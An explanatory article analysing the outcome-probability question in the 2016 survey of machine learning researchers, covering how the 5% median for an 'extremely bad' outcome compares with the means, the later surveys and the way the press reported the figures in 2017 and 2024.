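# The "extremely good" outcome probabilities in the 2016 survey of AI researchers

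## The 2016 survey and its question about good and bad outcomes

In May and June 2016, five researchers surveyed people who publish on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, about where their field was heading. In one question, they asked how good or bad it would be for humanity if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, and the median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". The median is the middle answer when all the answers for an outcome are put in order, so half of the respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 5% or more.

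People often quote that last number alone. One complaint is that the press highlighted it and passed over the good outcomes, each of which had a median at least four times as high. Judging the complaint requires knowing what the researchers asked and which of the five figures they emphasized themselves.

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' results page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). AI Impacts is a research group that studies when human-level AI might arrive and what it might do. Dafoe and Zhang worked in political science at Yale, and Evans at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The survey was the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third, from 2023.

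The team wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at either of two leading conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper with the main results, reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded, or 21%. They responded between 3 May and 28 June.

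### What the respondents read

By the survey's definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do any task both better than people and at lower cost. The questionnaire also tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI therefore arrives once people could build such machines, even if nobody has yet put them to work.

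The outcome question is in the third of seven parts of AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, right after a reminder of this definition. Respondents must assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then give a probability for each of the five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", as its "overall impact" on humanity "in the long run". The questionnaire's example of an extremely good outcome is "rapid growth in human flourishing", and its example of an extremely bad one is "human extinction". The five probabilities must add to 100%.

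Researchers had to assume that HLMI would arrive, even if they thought it nearly impossible. Their answers are therefore conditional on its arrival and don't reflect how likely they thought that was.

The question also doesn't specify a date for HLMI or define "the long run". Respondents disagreed widely about timing. In the paper's aggregate forecasts, people who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while people who took theirs in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. Some respondents were therefore picturing the 2040s and others the 2090s when they assigned probabilities to the same five outcomes.

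Only the two extreme outcomes come with an example, and the "e.g." before each shows that it is only an illustration. "Extremely bad" therefore includes human extinction and anything else a respondent considered about as bad, such as permanent tyranny. Respondents who feared lasting mass unemployment had to decide for themselves whether it was bad or extremely bad.

Earlier questions in a survey can affect later answers. Before reaching the outcome question, respondents had estimated when HLMI (or the automation of all jobs) would come. They had also judged an argument that AI systems doing their own research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. So they already had dramatic change in mind, but the survey had not yet shown them any argument that AI is dangerous. Such an argument, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, appears three parts later and concerns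 machines that pursue badly specified goals.

### Which figures the researchers put forward

A table in the paper's supplement gives all five medians. They add up to 80% rather than 100% because each is the median of a separate set of answers, and no one respondent need have given all five. The third of the four key findings in the main text is that researchers see HLMI as likely to turn out well, although catastrophe is possible. The paper then gives medians of 25% and 20% for the two good outcomes and, "by contrast", 10% and 5% for the two bad ones. The 20% median for a neutral outcome appears only in the table.

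A journalist who read as far as the findings would therefore have seen the good outcomes before the bad ones, but the abstract includes none of the five outcome figures. It reports predictions that AI will translate languages better than humans by 2024, drive trucks by 2027 and work as a surgeon by 2053, and that it has an even chance of outperforming humans in all tasks within 45 years. The abstract of *Viewpoint*, the version that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2018, also omits the outcome figures.

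Unlike the paper, the first summary that Grace, the survey's lead author, wrote for general readers emphasized the risk of a bad outcome. Grace (2017), *Some survey results!*, a blog post published on 8 June, within weeks of the paper's release, listed the findings she thought most interesting. One was that the median researcher gives AI "a one in twenty chance of being extremely bad on net". At the end of the list, she wrote that a group of scientists who see a 5% chance of something near extinction in their own project deserve special note, though she added that the figure might be unsurprising or might come from people misusing small probabilities. The post didn't mention the 20% and 25% figures for good outcomes.

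*AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017), posted on 28 June, includes a chart with one column for each respondent, in rough order of optimism. Each column shows how that person split 100% among all five outcomes, including the good ones.

### The earlier survey behind the question

The paper says that its definition of HLMI builds on one by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Judging by the two questionnaires, the outcome question almost certainly came from them too. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which they also told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and asked about its overall long-run impact on humanity. The five options have the same names, and the probabilities again had to total 100%.

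The 2016 survey set a much higher bar for HLMI than Müller and Bostrom's survey had. They defined it as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while the 2016 survey required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace wrote that the team raised the bar partly because they feared people had taken the old definition to mean fairly modest performance. The examples of outcomes also changed. Müller and Bostrom gave none for "extremely good", and beside "extremely bad" they wrote "existential catastrophe", Bostrom's term for extinction or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

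Of the 549 people surveyed, 170 (31%) responded, and they came from four very different groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. The second had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the project of building machines with broad, human-like ability. The third was made up of members of the Greek association for AI, and the fourth of the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. Response rates ranged from 65% among the AGI participants to 10% in the Greek association. The table gives each group's mean answers in percent, with the number of responses in the first column of figures.

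| Group | Responses | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 43 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Müller and Bostrom point out that these figures are means, although they report medians for their other main results. A few people who put 80% or 90% on catastrophe can pull a mean far above the median. The difference between their 18% for "extremely bad" and the 5% from 2016 therefore doesn't show that experts had become less worried, because some of it may come from comparing a mean with a median.

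More of the difference may come from who responded. The two conference groups gave 115 of the 170 responses, and their mean probabilities for an "extremely bad" outcome were 18% and 24%. The means were 6% and 8% among the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who look more like the NIPS and ICML researchers.

Müller and Bostrom also emphasized different results. In their abstract, they report that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (13% plus 18%), but they leave out the two good outcomes, which total 52%. Researchers who asked this question were therefore already in the habit of leading with the bad outcomes years before the press had the 2016 figures to report.

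### Who answered

People who already worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey on it, and people who find the subject silly may ignore it. Müller and Bostrom encountered the second problem. In their letter to the most-cited authors, they named the topic and said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI's promises, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then urged 28 of the people who had not replied to respond, and got three more responses.

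Grace's team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. Grace and colleagues write that the invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals and offered a financial reward, which was $250 for every tenth person, according to the questionnaire's closing page. The opening page describes its subject only as "progress in artificial intelligence" and gives a median time of 12 minutes. The thank-you page is the first to list Grace and Salvatier under the name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

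The team also compared public information on 406 respondents with that on a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded, and they call the differences small. That is fair for region of first degree but seems generous for standing in the field. Respondents were somewhat more junior, with an average of 2,740 citations against 4,528 for non-respondents, and 8.6 years in the field against 11.1. The citation gap is probably real, because it persists on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very highly cited researchers. Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents.

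It is hard to tell whether this skewed the outcome figures. Seniority and citations did not predict when respondents expected HLMI, which is mildly reassuring, but they could still be related to how good respondents expected the outcome to be. Checking public profiles also cannot show what the researchers who did not respond thought. Grace wrote in the post of 28 June that nearly four times as many researchers did not answer as did, "and we don't know" their views.

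The same post counts 355 people who answered the outcome question, three more than the 352 who, according to the paper, responded to the whole survey. No published source explains the difference, though three answers would hardly move a median. Grace writes that three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey got as far as this question, which implies that about 470 people began. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back to the 2016 respondents three years later, and in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) they analyse 472 people who had completed some part of the original survey. So 352 cannot be everyone who started, but it may be the number who got through some larger share of the questions. Zhang and colleagues write of "all 352 respondents", yet one of their analyses leaves 354 answers to the outcome question for 2016.

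Dropouts are a larger worry. Well over a hundred researchers agreed to take part but left before the outcome question. They had seen at least the opening page, and perhaps several screens about machines that surpass humans at everything, so a vague invitation could not stop the topic from affecting who left. If those who left were mainly people who thought the subject far-fetched, the answers lean towards researchers who took it seriously, though that could have raised the extremely good figure as easily as the extremely bad one. Grace guessed that the data represent "a reasonable slice" of the researchers who publish in good venues.

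## What the five median answers show

The five medians total only 80%, so no respondent can have given all five, and the "median researcher" in many summaries is not a real person. The respondent who gave the median of the 355 answers for "extremely good" may have given one of the highest or lowest answers for "on balance good". The total falls 20 points short of 100% because each median is taken separately, not because the remainder represents doubt or a sixth outcome.

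### Three invented researchers

Suppose that only three researchers, A, B and C, had answered the outcome question, with these percentages:

| | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Median | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Mean | 32 | 27 | 15 | 12 | 15 |

The medians are the same as those in the 2016 survey. B's answers are the closest to the medians and match four of the five, but B put 45% on a good outcome, where the median is 25%. The means add up to 100%, apart from rounding, because each person's answers add up to 100%.

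Adding the medians for separate outcomes can give a different result from taking the median of each person's total. For these three people, the medians add up to 45% for the two good outcomes and 15% for the two bad ones. But A gives the good outcomes a total of 95%, B gives them 65% and C gives them 15%, so the median total is 65%, and nobody's total is close to 45%. For the bad outcomes the totals are 0%, 15% and 65%, so the median total happens to equal the sum of the medians. Means can safely be added, and they give 58% for good outcomes and 27% for bad ones. The ratio of good to bad is therefore three to one using summed medians, more than four to one using median totals and about two to one using means.

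The median for "extremely bad" also gives almost no information about C, whose 40% pulls the mean up to 15%, three times the median. If C became much gloomier and answered 0, 0, 20, 10 and 70, all five medians would stay the same, while the mean for "extremely bad" would rise to 25%. The medians might shift if C gave the middle three answers in a different order.

People who hardly disagree could produce the same medians. If D answers 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, E answers 20, 45, 20, 10 and 5, and F answers 20, 25, 40, 10 and 5, all three put 5% on "extremely bad", so the mean is also 5%. Someone who knows only the five medians can't tell this group from one in which a third of the members expect disaster. On its own, a median of 5% is compatible with a mean anywhere from 2.5% (half the group answers 0% and half 5%) to a little above 50% (half answers 5% and half 100%).

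### The 2016 means

Dividing each median by 0.8 makes the five figures total 100%, giving 25%, 31%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. This raises every figure by a quarter, but there is no reason to think the missing points belong to the five outcomes in proportion to their medians. Rescaling also preserves the unsound ratio of three to one. For A, B and C, it puts "neutral" at 25% and "extremely bad" at 6%, although the mean for each outcome is 15%.

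Grace and colleagues gave only medians for this question in the real survey. The results page for the repeat survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), also includes the 2016 means, which can be used as a check.

| 2016 survey | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Median, rescaled | 25 | 31 | 25 | 12.5 | 6 |
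| Mean | 27 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 9 |

Rescaling the medians gives figures close to the means for the two good outcomes, but too high for "neutral". The largest proportional error is for "extremely bad", where the rescaled median is only about two thirds of the mean. Answers for that outcome can be at most 5 points below the median but can be far above it, which pushes the mean up.

Unlike the medians, the means can validly be added. On average, respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined 57% and the two bad ones 23%, a ratio of about five to two. This is still clearly optimistic, though less so than the 45% and 15% obtained by adding the medians.

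A separate analysis of the individual answers supports these figures. Zhang and colleagues scored the outcomes from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad", weighted each score by the probability a respondent gave it, and found an average of 0.52 for 2016. Applying the same scores to the five means also gives 0.52.

5% and 9% are both correct, but they measure different things. The median describes the respondent in the middle of the range, and a few extreme answers barely change it. The mean describes how much probability the group as a whole placed on an outcome, and extreme answers count in full. It is misleading to report one as the other, as Lubin did in a 2017 story for *Inverse* that presented the five medians as what researchers said "on average".

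The paper's forecast of an even chance of HLMI within 45 years comes from the mean of the respondents' individual probability curves, while its outcome figures are medians. Zhang and colleagues later switched to a median method for the dates, citing evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. That evidence supports using medians for dates, but it doesn't show that the median is a better guide to how widely researchers shared a worry. In the 2022 repeat of the survey, the median for "extremely bad" was still 5%, although the mean had risen from 9% to 14%.

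### One column for each person

Grace posted a chart in June 2017 that has one column for each respondent, so it doesn't require choosing between averages. The total area for each outcome represents its mean, and each column keeps one person's five answers together. A, B and C would appear as three very different columns, and D, E and F would have identical segments for the bad outcomes.

The chart therefore shows whether the worry is spread thinly across the field or concentrated in a few people. In 2016 it was partly both. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reprinted the chart beside its 2022 counterpart and reported that 3% of the 2016 respondents, or about 11 people, had put "extremely bad" at 50% or more. Since each of them answered between 50% and 100%, together they account for 1.5 to 3 points of the 9% mean. Without them the mean would still have been at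 least about 6%, so a good many less extreme respondents must also have answered well above 5%.

The chart is better for seeing the overall pattern than for counting people. Grace warned that the software may have distorted the widths of some columns or dropped some altogether.

The 2022 answers show that a median of 5% can hide wide disagreement. AI Impacts reports that a quarter of respondents put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 0% and 48% put it at 10% or more, so only about a quarter gave an answer in between.

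### Four misreadings of the 5%

The 5% figure is a median, so at least half the group gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more. Some readers instead take it to mean that 5% of researchers expect human extinction. Grace corrects this in the 2023 post and remarks that it would be "much less alarming" if it were true. In the chart, only 3% thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not.

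In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe the median of 2% from their own 2019 survey as "2% noting it could lead to human extinction", although their main text reports it correctly. The appendix wording presents a probability as a share of people and equates "extremely bad" with extinction.

The question gave extinction only as an example, so the 5% also covers other disasters, and the share that refers to extinction is unclear. In 2022, AI Impacts tried to find out by asking some respondents for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was again 5%. Grace guesses from this that much of the "extremely bad" probability refers to disasters on the scale of extinction.

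The guess is reasonable, but the evidence is rough, and a match between two medians of 5% can't settle what the 2016 respondents had in mind. The new wording still combined extinction with permanent loss of control, and different people answered it. Other respondents in 2022 were asked a narrower question, about the same catastrophe happening because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, even though a special case can't be more probable than the general one. AI Impacts suggests that chance differences between the groups may explain this, or that the more specific story may have sounded more likely.

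The medians also assume that HLMI will exist. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of HLMI ever arriving, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it did, would put the overall chance of that outcome at 2.5%. The published date forecasts don't show how likely the group as a whole thought HLMI was to ever arrive, because Grace and colleagues fitted each person's forecast to a curve that eventually reaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the same kind of curve, note that some respondents may believe HLMI will never come. The 5% is also not an upper limit on the danger from AI in general, because respondents were judging the impact of HLMI and not of disasters that weaker systems might cause before it.

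The 5% also has no deadline, so it is not a forecast for this century and nobody can convert it into a yearly risk. The 2023 survey included a question about extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years, according to the popular science site IFLScience.

### Whether the two extremes match

The examples in the question suggest that the two ends of the scale are not equally far from neutral. Human extinction is permanent and close to the worst thing that could happen to humanity. "Rapid growth in human flourishing" is very good, but it could describe a few decades of fast progress against disease and poverty. Its natural opposite would be a rapid decline in flourishing, and the natural opposite of extinction would be something like a lasting near-utopia. So even apart from the trouble with comparing medians, the medians of 20% and 5% may not mean that researchers found an extremely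 good outcome four times as likely as an equally extreme bad one.

If respondents followed the examples, they used a lower threshold for "extremely good" than for "extremely bad", and some of the 20% for "extremely good" covers futures much less extreme than extinction. A question about a permanent near-utopia would presumably have drawn a lower figure. Respondents may instead have ignored the examples and treated the two labels as equally extreme in opposite directions, which would make the comparison fairer. The survey offers no way to tell which they did, since everyone saw the same pair of examples.

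The mismatch matters most when someone condenses the answers into a single verdict. Zhang and colleagues used a scale on which one point of probability on "extremely good" cancels one point on "extremely bad". They describe researchers' outlook as net positive, based on the average of 0.52, which is about halfway between "more or less neutral" and "on balance good". But someone who thinks extinction is far worse than rapid growth in flourishing is good would give "extremely bad" more weight. With the 2016 means and the other scores unchanged, the total falls to zero if "extremely bad" counts for about −8 instead of −2, or roughly four times as much as "extremely good". Many people would weight extinction at least that heavily, but others would not, especially if they took "extremely bad" to include disasters from which humanity could recover.

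## How the press reported the results in 2017

Few headlines from 2017 fit the complaint that the press highlighted the 5%. On *Media*, a page of her website, Grace cites a count of 137 news stories about the paper, made by Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research. She lists 23 stories and blog posts from 2017. Twenty of the titles are about when machines will match or overtake people, two are about threatened jobs, and one, from the British radio station LBC, is "Anything we can do, they can do better". None mentions the 5%, extinction or any other answer to the outcome question, whereas several of the 2024 headlines on the same page lead with the 5%.

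*New Scientist* and *Newsweek* both put the year 2060 in their titles. The BBC asked how long it would take for "your job" to be automated, and ZDNet said truck drivers would be out of work by 2027 and surgeons by 2053. The Finnish magazine *Tekniikan Maailma* ran the most ominous title, announcing that a godlike "Homo Deus" would displace present-day humans and also giving the date 2060.

Grace calls her list abridged, and she chose what to keep, so it is not a random sample. It leaves out at least one story, from the news site *Inverse*, that had the 5% in its headline. It is also hard to tell from a title which figures appear further down a story.

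### Outcome figures in the text

The table sorts twenty accounts of the survey, from news sites, trade publications and blogs, by the outcome figures in their text. These accounts aren't a random sample either, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

| Outcome figures in the text | Accounts |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Only the 5% | 6 |
| The 5%, with a remark that most researchers expect AI to be beneficial | 1 |
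| Figures for both good and bad outcomes | 3 |

Half of the articles did not cover the outcome question. The World Economic Forum published two of these. In *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*, which first ran in *Business Insider*, Weller and Gould (2017) wrote that AI could automate all human tasks by 2051. That date is ten years earlier than the paper's, and they omitted that the paper's date marks only an even chance. The other article, *This is when a robot is going to take your job*, also covered only dates and jobs.

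*MIT Technology Review* probably left out the outcome probabilities too. Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017) appears to be a reprint of the *MIT Technology Review* story, and covers only the predicted dates and their reliability. Big Think's *Here's when machines will take your job, as predicted by A.I. gurus* attributes the same doubts about the dates to *MIT Technology Review* and gives no outcome probabilities.

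The most likely reason that articles left out the outcome probabilities is that the paper's abstract gives the dates but none of the outcomes. Becker's Hospital Review's *When will AI beat humans?* lists five tasks with their years, all of which are in the abstract. Some writers clearly read further, though. Fabius Maximus' blog post *A Timeline for the Extinction of Jobs by Machines* (2017) quotes the first two of the paper's four key findings and stops just before the third, which has the outcome figures.

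Two gloomy stories did not use the survey's 5% median probability for an outcome as bad as extinction, though it would have been the obvious evidence for either. Government Technology's *How soon will artificial intelligence beat humans at our own game?* opens by suggesting that fears of machines taking over the world "may not be completely unfounded". Miller (2017), in *Machines Will Take Your Job in _____ Years*, describes "our artificially intelligent overlords" showing humanity the door. Both articles go on to describe the threat as automation.

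The other two accounts without outcome figures covered the survey itself in less detail. A contributor's piece in HuffPost used the 2060 date to introduce reassuring quotations from two technology executives, both clients of the same public relations firm. Lubin listed many forecasts, from Angry Birds to mathematical research, in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything* for *Inverse*, and left the outcomes for a separate story.

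### "Only" 5%

Six accounts gave the 5% and no other outcome figure, as the complaint describes, but all six used it to reassure readers.

Cheyenne MacDonald's story for the *Daily Mail*, *AI will outperform humans in all tasks in just 45 years*, is mostly about lost jobs. Near the end, MacDonald writes "The news isn't all bad, though", because the probability of an extremely bad outcome, like human extinction, "is only 5 percent". The probability of one of the good outcomes would have been a more natural choice there. AI Business wrote that the 5% "should put our minds at ease". Shortlist's *Robots will be able to perform almost all tasks better than humans* told readers not to worry, because "We'll be fine! Probably!"

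Nature World News (2017) also wrote "only a 5 percent chance", and added that the respondents believed humans would still be around to deal with AI. Sandle, in *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything*, asked whether there were dangers ahead and answered that there was "only a 5 per cent chance" of computers threatening human extinction. LBC (2017) attributed the figure to "computer calculations", although it came from researchers' guesses, and applied it to a doomsday like the one in the *Terminator* films.

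These six accounts probably stem from decisions at two newsrooms, *New Scientist* and the *Daily Mail*, to print the 5% without the good outcomes. The other outlets seem to have copied them. Sandle, writing for *Digital Journal*, cites *New Scientist*. Nature World News and AI Business share a quotation from a Sheffield academic, and Nature World News also describes Elon Musk's reply to *New Scientist*'s post about the survey. *New Scientist* is therefore the likely source for all three, and its story very probably included the 5%. LBC and Shortlist seem to have worked from the *Daily Mail*, because both say that low-paid workers are most at risk, a point that appears in a box in the *Mail*'s story but not in the paper.

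Future Timeline's *Future milestones in AI predicted by experts* (2017) came closer to the paper's finding. It contrasted the researchers' optimism with the *Terminator* films and said that the majority believe AI will benefit humanity, "with only a 5% chance" of an extremely bad result. The claim about the majority may well be true, but the published medians don't show how many researchers believed this. Future Timeline also changed the survey's "e.g. human extinction" to "i.e. causing human extinction", which turns an example of an extremely bad outcome into its definition.

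### Stories with figures for both sides

The headline of Lubin's *Inverse* article, "There's a 5% Chance A.I. Leads to Extinction-Level Disaster", is the best evidence for the complaint. It ran above a still from a *Terminator* film and the line "Time to start paying attention?" Someone who saw only these would not have learned about the good outcomes, or that the 5% figure was conditional on HLMI existing.

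The article is much more balanced than its headline. In the first sentence, Lubin describes experts as "generally optimistic" but aware of major risks. He then gives all five medians in order, calling the last one "the scary part", and ends by reminding readers of the 20% chance that everything will turn out extremely well.

Even so, the bad outcomes got far more space. The respondents had not explained how AI could go wrong, so Lubin added warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking about an arms race in autonomous weapons. Lubin included nothing similar about what an extremely good future might be like. The weapons are also an odd illustration of the 5%, because countries could build them long before machines could do every human job.

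Hans (2017) compared the probabilities in a single sentence of *When Machines Overtake Us*, written for the technology site *RTInsights*. He wrote that most experts are optimistic, then gave 25% for a "good" outcome and 5% for an "extremely bad" one, a figure he called "either reassuringly low or surprisingly high" depending on the reader's temperament. The pairing is slightly mismatched, because the counterpart of "extremely bad" is "extremely good", not "good". Readers would still have learned that researchers considered a good outcome more likely than an extremely bad one.

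### What the researchers highlighted

Like reporters, Grace and AI Impacts picked out the 5%. Grace listed eight main results in a post of 8 June 2017, and AI Impacts reprinted them on its survey page as "key interesting results". Two of the eight include the 5%, and none includes a median for a good outcome. The survey page does reproduce the paper's table, with all five medians, just above the list.

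The list can't have shaped the first stories, because LBC's piece is dated 4 June, Hans's 5 June and Nature World News's 6 June, all before Grace posted it. Six of her eight results are about the timing of AI or how the wording of a question changes the forecasts, so she and the reporters largely agreed on what the main news was. They also picked the same outcome figure from the table, but used it for opposite purposes. The *Daily Mail* offered the 5% as comfort, while Grace wrote that it was "worthy of special note".

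The first of the two items, on support for AI safety arguments, makes her reason for including the 5% clearer. She wrote that worry about AI seemed to be going mainstream among researchers, but that it was hard to tell whether the people voicing it were a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". She cited the 5% alongside other answers that suggested the concern was widespread. For example, two thirds of respondents thought that Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals described a problem of at least moderate importance. The good-outcome figures matter much less to whether concern was confined to a fringe, since a researcher can be hopeful overall and still take the danger seriously.

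That defence works for the item on safety arguments but is less convincing for a general list of the most interesting results, which surely should have included the paper's finding that researchers expected HLMI to turn out well. Grace did publish fuller results on 28 June, in the chart of every respondent's answers, and wrote that this result seemed particularly interesting to people outside AI forecasting.

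### Scott Alexander's review

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the paper at length on Slate Star Codex in June 2017, and disclosed at the end that its lead author was his girlfriend. He found the questions about risk the most interesting part, but made almost no use of the 5% median in discussing them.

He started instead with the answers on Russell's argument. About 70% of respondents agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field. This 5% is a share of researchers, and readers could easily confuse it with the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, which was also 5%. Only 1.4% of respondents thought working on the problem now was much more valuable than working on other problems.

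Alexander suspected that these answers were inconsistent. He multiplied three rough shares: the 50% of experts who saw at least a one in ten chance of human-level AI within ten years, the 40% who thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and the 70% who accepted Russell's point. This gave about 14% who might believe that AI could arrive soon and be superintelligent and hostile. The calculation is right only if the three views are unrelated, and he admitted that he had no individual answers to check it against.

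Near the end, he compares the five outcomes with Müller and Bostrom's results. He gives "more or less neutral" as 40%, although the paper's median is 20%. The paper's medians add up to only 80%, so the extra 20 points bring his list to 100% and make it look like one coherent forecast. The error also makes researchers seem far more indifferent than they were.

He concluded that the results looked "pretty much the same" as those from Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors. His numbers don't support this very well, since he had 40% for neutral where they had 19%, and 25% for good where they had 40%. He was also comparing medians with means. But the 2016 means, which AI Impacts published years later, do support his conclusion. They are within one percentage point of the most-cited authors' means for the neutral, bad and extremely bad outcomes, and the two good outcomes total 57% in one survey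 and 60% in the other.

Alexander offered an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of the survey as a whole and did not choose between them. In the optimistic reading, experts think things will probably be fine and everyone can calm down. In the pessimistic reading, experts accept most of the reasons for concern but are not concerned, much as people agree that they should give their spare money to the poor but keep it anyway. In his summary, many experts think the arguments are worth investigating, but very few see an emergency.

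### Whether to quote the 5% alone

The best reason for singling out the 5% is that extinction can't be undone and would rule out every good future that might have followed. After an outcome that is only bad on balance, people would still be there to repair the damage. A patient considering an operation would want to know about a 5% risk of death, even if the surgeon expected the operation to go well.

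It also matters who gave the answer. Scientists usually have reasons to think well of their own field, and groups of them rarely report a sizeable chance that its success would be a catastrophe. But researchers might overrate how much their work will change the world, which would inflate the probabilities they gave to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

Grace's caveat that people may have misused small probabilities is also important. Respondents had to divide 100% among five boxes. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely might have put 5 in the last box because it is a small round number, without considering whether 1 or 0.1 would be closer. An error like that hardly matters for the good outcomes, where 24% and 25% mean much the same. But 5% is fifty times 0.1%, so the error could make extinction look much more likely than the respondent believed.

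The caveat is more convincing for the median than for the survey as a whole. The mean was 9% because some answers were well above 5%, and those are harder to explain as a casual way of writing "very unlikely". Grace later relied less on the exact number. In comments on the 2023 survey carried by OODA Loop, she called researchers' general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" much more telling than the percentage. OODA Loop also quoted the philosopher Émile Torres, who objected that surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record" as forecasts. That objection applies to the 20% and 25% for good outcomes as much as to the 5%.

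Quoting only the 5% probability of an extremely bad outcome arguably misrepresents what respondents expected. On average, they gave good outcomes more than twice as much probability as bad ones, and readers could not infer this from the 5% alone.

The six accounts that gave only the 5% figure did not mention the "on balance bad" outcome. Their readers could easily have taken 5% for the whole chance of things going wrong, which respondents put at 23% on average.

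With nothing to compare it to, a 5% chance can seem frightening or comforting depending on how it is described. Lubin called it "the scary part", while AI Business treated it as a reason to relax. Hans included a good outcome for comparison in only a few more words, so lack of space is a poor reason for leaving one out.

The 5% is a sensible figure to lead with when the subject is how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, but a poor one when the subject is what AI researchers expect, as it was in most of the 2017 coverage. The argument from extinction also doesn't justify the six accounts that gave the 5% alone, because it depends on 5% being a large risk, and those accounts described it as small.

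## Repeat surveys and the extinction headlines of 2024

Researchers have published answers to the outcome question from three surveys since 2016, one by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 and two by AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023. The median probability for "extremely good" was still 20% in 2019, but it was 10% in 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every AI Impacts survey. Several reporters presented that figure as reassuring in 2017, but in January 2024 it appeared in headlines about extinction.

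The table gives medians in percent, with means in brackets. The means for 2016 and 2022 come from AI Impacts, and the 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The main text of Zhang and colleagues' paper gives only medians for 2019.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the question | 355 | 373 | 559 | 2,704 |
| Extremely good | 20 (27) | 20 | 10 (24) | 10 (23) |
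| On balance good | 25 (30) | 27 | 20 (26) | 25 (29) |
| More or less neutral | 20 (20) | 16 | 15 (18) | 20 (21) |
| On balance bad | 10 (14) | 10 | 10 (17) | 15 (18) |
| Extremely bad | 5 (9) | 2 | 5 (14) | 5 (9) |

The halving overstates the change, because the mean for "extremely good" fell only from 27% to 23% between 2016 and 2023. Over the same period, the mean for "on balance bad" rose by four points, and no other mean moved by more than one. The mean for "extremely bad" rose to 14% in 2022 but had returned to its 2016 level by 2023.

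Respondents were still optimistic overall. In 2023 they gave the two good outcomes 52% on average and the two bad ones 27%. That is a ratio of about two to one, compared with five to two in 2016. On Zhang and colleagues' scale from +2 to −2, the average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019. Calculated from the published means, it was about 0.29 in 2022 and 0.39 in 2023.

The median for "extremely good" had already halved in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts stopped accepting responses to that survey on 3 August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't explain the drop.

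### How far the surveys are comparable

Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI for most of their respondents. Machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, a lower bar than in 2016. AI Impacts therefore warns against comparing much of the 2019 data directly with its own. But Zhang and colleagues kept the old definition for the people they recontacted from 2016, and found no significant difference in outlook between the two groups. The rise in the average score from 0.52 to 0.59 wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.08), so the 2019 survey is only weak evidence that researchers had become more optimistic.

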